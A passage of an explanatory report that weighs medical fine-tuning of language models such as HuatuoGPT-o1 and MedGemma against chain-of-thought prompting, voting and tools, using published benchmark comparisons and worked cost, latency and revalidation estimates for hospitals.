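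Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, used the last two methods in turn. They started with 192,000 exam questions, dropped the easy and ambiguous ones, and rewrote 40,000 of the rest without answer options so that the model couldn't guess a letter. One question describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heartbeat and a weak, enlarged heart, and asks for the cause. The answer is a long-standing, abnormally fast heart rhythm.

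GPT-4o first tried to solve each problem. If its answer was wrong, it went back to an earlier idea, tried a new one, checked its work or corrected it, for up to three rounds. Once it found the right answer, it rewrote its attempts as one continuous line of reasoning, including the false starts. A smaller model, Llama 3.1, was trained to imitate 20,000 of these traces and then trained on another 20,000 problems using rewards. It received 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for answering without reasoning.

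Checking the answers was harder than in mathematics because a disease can have several names. A program that looked for the exact words graded only 70.5% to 74.5% of a sample of answers correctly, so the team used GPT-4o, which graded about 95% correctly.

A model trained on traces or by this kind of reinforcement learning no longer needs a chain-of-thought prompt, but it still writes the chain, which the user pays for. If such a model does well, that supports step-by-step reasoning and doesn't show that a model can do without it.

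### The replacement argument

The claim that tuning makes the techniques unnecessary needs three premises:

1. Medical training makes a model better at diagnosing patients, and not only at exam questions.
2. The trained model gains little from written reasoning, voting or tools.
3. A hospital has no better option, such as a stronger general model.

If all three premises were true, a hospital could pay for training once and then use direct answering. But a tuned model's high exam score supports only part of the first premise. The relevant comparison is between a medical model and its base model, the general model its developers started from.

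### Tuned models against their own base models

The early results were poor. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with their base models, which were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Most of the training was continued pretraining on journal articles, though some models were also trained on question–answer pairs.

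A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so the team searched up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples for each model separately and kept the best. They counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant.

| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
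| Exam-style questions, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Part of this was a formatting problem. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to choose among the option letters, the medical models' share of losses on exam-style questions without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. The medical models had apparently become worse at giving an answer the program could read. Their share of wins rose only to 16.9%, so in most comparisons the medical training still made no measurable difference.

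The format problem could also favour medical models. When the prompt had no examples, Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel beat their base model, Llama 2 70B, in most comparisons on clinical notes. The base model had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas the medical models' training included conversations. Their advantage may therefore come more from learning to respond to requests than from learning to read clinical notes.

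The team then fine-tuned each medical model and its base model on the same test-specific questions. The medical models scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher than their base models on exam questions, but did not outperform them on clinical notes.

Those models are now several generations old, and newer training works better, at least on exams. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares Google's medical models with Gemma 3, the general model they are built on. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter text model by distillation, in which a model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. The larger model answered medical questions, including about 200,000 synthetic ones. Google then used reinforcement learning. It skipped further pretraining on medical text because Gemma 3 had already trained on a very large general collection.

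| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| MedMCQA | 45.4% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 74.2% |
| PubMedQA | 68.4% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 11.6% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 25.7% |

These gains are large, but Google didn't test the models under the same conditions. It labels the larger MedGemma's exam scores "with test-time scaling", meaning the model used extra computation while answering, but Gemma 3's scores have no such label. Google also ran MedGemma at temperature zero and Gemma 3 at its default temperature. The 4-billion-parameter models allow a fairer comparison because neither has the label, and MedGemma still scores almost 14 points higher on MedQA.

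MedGemma's training included the official practice questions for MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. It included nothing from MedXpertQA, where the larger model gained ten points and the smaller one gained less than three. So some of the improvement carries over to new exam questions, but the small model's gains seem to come mostly from the kinds of question it was trained on.

### Which part of the training helps

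The HuatuoGPT-o1 experiments come closest to separating the effects of the four kinds of training. Chen, Cai and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested each version on five question sets. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Training | MedQA | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 58.7% | 58.4% |
| Exam questions with the correct option | 60.0% | 58.2% |
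| Written responses, no reasoning | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| Short reasoning traces | 66.6% | 61.0% |
| Long reasoning traces | 69.0% | 63.0% |
| Written responses, then reinforcement learning | 66.4% | 62.2% |
| Long traces, then reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 66.6% |

Training on the correct options alone produced almost no gain. Training on GPT-4o's written responses, without the reasoning behind them, added nearly three points, so part of the benefit comes from learning how to respond, or from facts in the responses. Training on the long reasoning traces added almost two more points.

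Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the version of the model that reasoned at length and 1.1 points to the version that didn't reason. After this training, the two versions were 4.3 points apart.

This experiment tested training on responses without reasoning, a control missing from Huang and colleagues' m1 study, in which a model improved after training on 1,000 reasoning traces. Training without reasoning gave about 60% of the average gain from training on long traces. When reinforcement learning followed both kinds of training, that share fell to just under half. The version with the highest average had learned chain-of-thought reasoning, the technique that fine-tuning was supposed to replace.

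The gain was smaller for a stronger base model. On a slightly different set of tests, the full procedure raised the average score from 55.4% to 63.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 70.3% to 73.4% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model has never learned. One of Huang and colleagues' test questions, about the arteries of the nose, depended on knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The small model trained on 1,000 traces lacked this fact and answered incorrectly, even though it wrote the longest reasoning. The version trained on 23,000 traces had the fact and answered correctly after a short argument. This is one example, chosen by the team, but it suggests that a larger training set can add knowledge as well as a habit of reasoning.

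### Whether the gains reach patients' records

Some of the improvement carries over to interactive cases. The *MedGemma Technical Report* includes results on AgentClinic's simulated consultations. On 200 cases built from hospital records, MedGemma 27B diagnosed 46.0% correctly and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed 35.2%. The difference of about 22 cases is probably too large to be chance. On 215 cases built from exam questions, the gap was 5.5 points, which could be chance.

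On questions about real hospital notes, the gain almost disappears. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), MedGemma 27B answered 90.7% of 962 such questions correctly and Gemma 3 27B answered 90.3%, a difference of about four questions.

The medical model did worse than its base at extracting results from laboratory reports on all four collections tested. On one of them, a set of synthetic American reports, it scored 5 out of 100 and Gemma 3 scored 52. A gap that wide probably reflects both misreading and failure to produce the required format, but either would be a problem for a hospital.

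Tuning can also damage general abilities. MedGemma 27B scored 60.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of hard exam questions, while Gemma 3, the model it was tuned from, scored 67.5%. With about 12,000 questions, a seven-point drop is too large to be chance, though Google calls the decreases minor. The drop could matter for a model that also has to follow a long list of instructions or write a letter to a patient.

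So the premise that medical training improves diagnosis has some support from AgentClinic, much more from exams, and little from tests on hospital documents.

### Whether tuned models still need the techniques

A fine-tuned model can probably still gain from these techniques. Google reported its best MedGemma text scores with test-time scaling, which uses extra computation when the model answers. The m1 models also kept improving as they wrote longer reasoning, and the thinking version of KMed-31B beat the non-thinking one.

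Voting also helps some fine-tuned models. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiment, the small MedGemma was still sensitive to the order of the answer options after its medical training, and a vote across different orders scored four points higher than a single order did on average.

Zhong and colleagues' work on clinical calculations is the clearest test of a tool. A calculator program added 17 points to their fine-tuned model's score, while fine-tuning added only three points to a model that already had the program.

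Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't help every medical model. It lowered MedGemma's score on Indian exam questions, although a tight limit on output length may explain part of the loss. It also lowered the scores of most medical models in Wu and colleagues' test on clinical text. But general models also lost accuracy on those clinical tasks, so those losses don't show that medical training made reasoning redundant.

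Some tools supply information that training can't, even in principle. A model's weights can store the normal range for potassium but not a patient's level this morning, so a tool has to retrieve it. Weights also go out of date when a guideline changes, while a search can find the new version the same day.

### General models against tuned ones

A hospital isn't limited to one base model, so it also matters whether tuned models beat the best general ones. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives a useful comparison because Google makes both kinds. It also includes Qwen3 VL 4B, a small general model from Alibaba. The MedGemma 27B in this table is a version that also reads images.

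| Test | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 69.1% | 76.8% | 85.3% | 95.1% |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 16.4% | 17.5% | 21.8% | 78.2% |
| Questions on hospital notes | 80.4% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| Skin photographs | 73.5% | 68.0% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| Microscope images of tissue | 70.0% | 41.8% | 71.6% | 59.1% |
| Photographs of the retina | 76.8% | 41.9% | 75.3% | 63.4% |

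The general models do better on the text tests. Gemini 3 Pro is presumably far larger than MedGemma, and its 56-point lead on MedXpertQA is much more than any medical training has added to a model of MedGemma's size. Qwen3 VL 4B also beat the medical model with the same number of parameters on every text test here, so size can't explain that result. Qwen3 VL 4B comes from a different and stronger family of base models, and that mattered more than Google's medical training.

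On tissue and retinal images, the medical models clearly outperform even Gemini 3 Pro. Google trained MedGemma on more than 32 million patches of tissue images and almost 200,000 retinal photographs, and such images are probably scarce in a general model's training data.

In the Medmarks suite, Warner and colleagues found that medical models outscored their base models on nearly every benchmark, but general models from the leading companies ranked highest. Baichuan M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, had almost the same win rate on the checkable tasks as Qwen3 235B Thinking, a general model of the same size (0.598 against 0.603), and a higher win rate on open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516). Baichuan M2, with only 32 billion parameters, roughly matched Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the open-ended tasks (0.476 against 0.471). Medical training may therefore help more with open-ended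 answers than multiple-choice scores suggest, although language models judged those answers and may have favoured a particular style.

Some researchers no longer test medical models. *MedTextWeaver* (2026), which describes a system for editing medical text, leaves them out on the grounds that general models have consistently done better. It cites as an example a 2025 study in which GPT-4 beat Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B. This is weak support, because GPT-4 would be expected to beat any model with seven billion parameters, whether or not it was fine-tuned for medicine.

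The strongest tuned models have sometimes scored about the same as general ones. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that Google's Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on MedQA. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2%, a difference of about 11 questions. In 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin scored close to Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA. These comparisons use different underlying models, so they can't show how much the medical training contributed.

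### Where tuning is worth it

The case for fine-tuning is much stronger when the task is narrow and the hospital has examples of it. Google wrote questions about synthetic health records, such as whether a patient's medication followed a particular diagnosis, and trained MedGemma 27B on them with reinforcement learning. The training questions covered only 42 patients. On questions about 19 other patients, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 93.6%, which removed about half the errors and put the model above o3 (92.5%). The test used the same 42 types of question as the training, so the result doesn't show a general improvement in reading records, but a hospital that needs the same few questions answered every day wouldn't need one.

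Similarly, the small MedGemma scored 25 out of 100 on the synthetic American laboratory reports, while its successor, trained on 497 such reports among other documents, scored 64. In another experiment in the *MedGemma Technical Report*, fine-tuning on labelled images of bowel tissue raised the small model's score for classifying them from 32.8 to 94.5. A prompt is unlikely to produce a gain like that, because the model has to learn what the images look like.

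The other common arguments are practical. A small model can run on a hospital's own computers, so patient data stays on site and the system works without an internet connection. The *MedGemma Technical Report* recommends MedGemma over a large commercial model when a hospital needs either of these, or needs a frozen model, whose weights will not change after testing. It reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma 4B and the most expensive model in its comparison.

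However, a hospital doesn't need to tune a local model to get privacy and offline use. It could run an untuned Qwen model on the same hardware, with chain-of-thought prompting, a vote over its answers or a calculator. Since that model beat MedGemma on text, the hospital would need to test both on its own cases before paying for any training.

### What a case costs

Companies usually charge by the token, with a higher price for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. For *n* independent samples of the same case, the cost is:

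$$C = n\,(T_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}) + F$$

Here $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written, the *p* terms are their prices, and *F* is any fee for tools. Suppose reading costs $1 per million tokens, writing costs $10 per million, and the case description is 2,000 tokens. Reading the case then costs $0.002. A 50-token direct answer adds $0.0005, and a 500-token trace adds $0.005.

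A tool loop costs more than you would expect from its short outputs, because the model rereads everything at each step. Suppose it makes ten calls, writes 200 tokens in each, and gets 1,800 tokens back from each of nine searches. If the prompt starts at 2,000 tokens, it grows by another 2,000 at each step, and the model reads 110,000 tokens in total. Reading costs $0.11, writing costs $0.02, and the nine searches cost $0.09 at one cent each.

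The last column of the table shows how many cases it would take for a $5,000 tuning run to pay for itself, if the tuned model could replace each option with a direct answer at the same price per token:

$$N = \frac{\text{cost of tuning}}{C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{direct}}}$$

| Option | Cost per case | Cases to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | $0.0025 | – |
| One 500-token trace | $0.007 | 1.1 million |
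| Five traces and a vote | $0.035 | 154,000 |
| Twenty traces and a vote | $0.14 | 36,000 |
| Ten-step search loop | $0.22 | 23,000 |

A hospital with 100 cases a day would recover the cost of fine-tuning in about a year if it would otherwise run twenty traces per case, but in about 30 years if it would otherwise run one. Recent studies have mostly found that voting adds two points or less, so many hospitals would compare fine-tuning with a single trace, and in that comparison it almost never saves money. If the provider charged only once for reading the shared prompt, twenty traces would cost $0.102 and the break-even point would move to about 50,000 cases.

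The assumption of equal accuracy matters far more than the prices. If the tuned model were one percentage point less accurate, using it would save $5,000 but lead to about 360 more misdiagnoses among those 36,000 patients, a saving of about $14 per extra error. In the HuatuoGPT-o1 experiments, the version that reasoned at length wrote an average of 712 tokens, compared with 82 for the version without reasoning. At the prices above, the extra tokens would cost $6.30 per 1,000 questions and yield about 43 more right answers, or about 15 cents for each one.

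For the hardest cases, computing costs little compared with tests, which cost thousands of dollars per patient in Microsoft's simulated work-ups.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use if it writes more tokens. Warner and colleagues found that models that users can download needed up to five times as many tokens as commercial ones. If an open model writes 2,500 tokens where a commercial one writes 500, its price per token has to be one-fifth of the commercial model's for the output to cost the same.

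A hospital that runs a model locally pays for a machine instead of for each token, even when the machine is idle. At an assumed $2 an hour, one graphics processor costs $17,520 a year. With 100 cases a day, that is 48 cents per case, more than the price of twenty traces from a commercial provider. With 10,000 cases a day, if one processor could handle them, it would be about half a cent. So a small tuned model saves money only if it handles many cases or the hospital already owns the hardware.

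### Delay

Because a model writes one token at a time, a longer trace takes longer. At 100 tokens per second, which is again an assumed figure, a direct answer takes half a second and a 500-token trace takes five seconds. Twenty such traces would take 100 seconds one after another, but they don't depend on each other, so with enough computers they can run in parallel and the vote can be taken as soon as the slowest finishes. A tool loop can't run in parallel in the same way, because each request depends on the result of the previous one.

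Hassanein and colleagues measured the delay in their study of mouth lesions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took an average of 34.7 seconds with the direct prompt and 55.5 seconds with the chain-of-thought prompt, according to a table in the paper. The text gives the same figures in milliseconds, which is much less plausible for a model that has to process a photograph and write a reply.

The number of visible tokens also rose, from 72 to 152. If response times are in seconds, the model took about 21 seconds longer to write 80 more tokens. That is only about four tokens per second, so most of the additional time probably went into hidden reasoning, which providers generally charge for too. In the team's statistical model, response time had no clear relation to accuracy.

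The importance of a 21-second delay depends on how often the user has to wait. A radiologist who submits a case and reads the answer later won't notice it. In a consultation with 14 requests, about the number physicians made in SDBench, waiting 21 seconds each time would add almost five minutes.

### Retraining and revalidation

The computing for a tuning run can be cheap. Huang and colleagues trained their small models in minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, and the 32-billion-parameter one in a few hours on 16. Four hours on 16 processors, at an assumed $3 per processor per hour, would cost $192. Collecting the training cases, having experts check them, and testing the result are likely to cost more.

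A hospital may also have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever a better base model appears. Meditron-70B is a medical version of Llama 2, and by the time of Jeong and colleagues' study, the general Llama 3 model with only eight billion parameters ranked above it on a public leaderboard for medical question answering. A prompt, a voting program or a calculator is usually easier to move to a new model, but it may not work as well there, as the little effect that Kopka and Feufel's prompts had on GPT-5.2 suggests.

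Each new version needs a full test, because retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well. When Google updated the small MedGemma to version 1.5, its MedQA score rose from 64.4% to 69.1%, but its PubMedQA score fell from 73.4% to 67.6%, and its score for answering questions about one set of medical scans fell from 72.3 to 59.8. Google also changed the prompts, so the training may not explain all of these differences.

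If two physicians each spend ten minutes on each of 500 test cases, at $120 an hour, their time costs $20,000, four times as much as the tuning run in the example. Adding the two brings the total to $25,000 and raises the break-even point against twenty traces from about 36,000 cases to about 182,000. At 100 cases a day, reaching that point would take five years, and the hospital would probably want a newer base model before then.

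A hospital has to test a general model too, so only the additional testing counts against tuning. A commercial provider can also change or withdraw its model, and the hospital then has to repeat its tests on the provider's schedule. A hospital that runs frozen weights locally decides when to update, whether or not it has tuned them.
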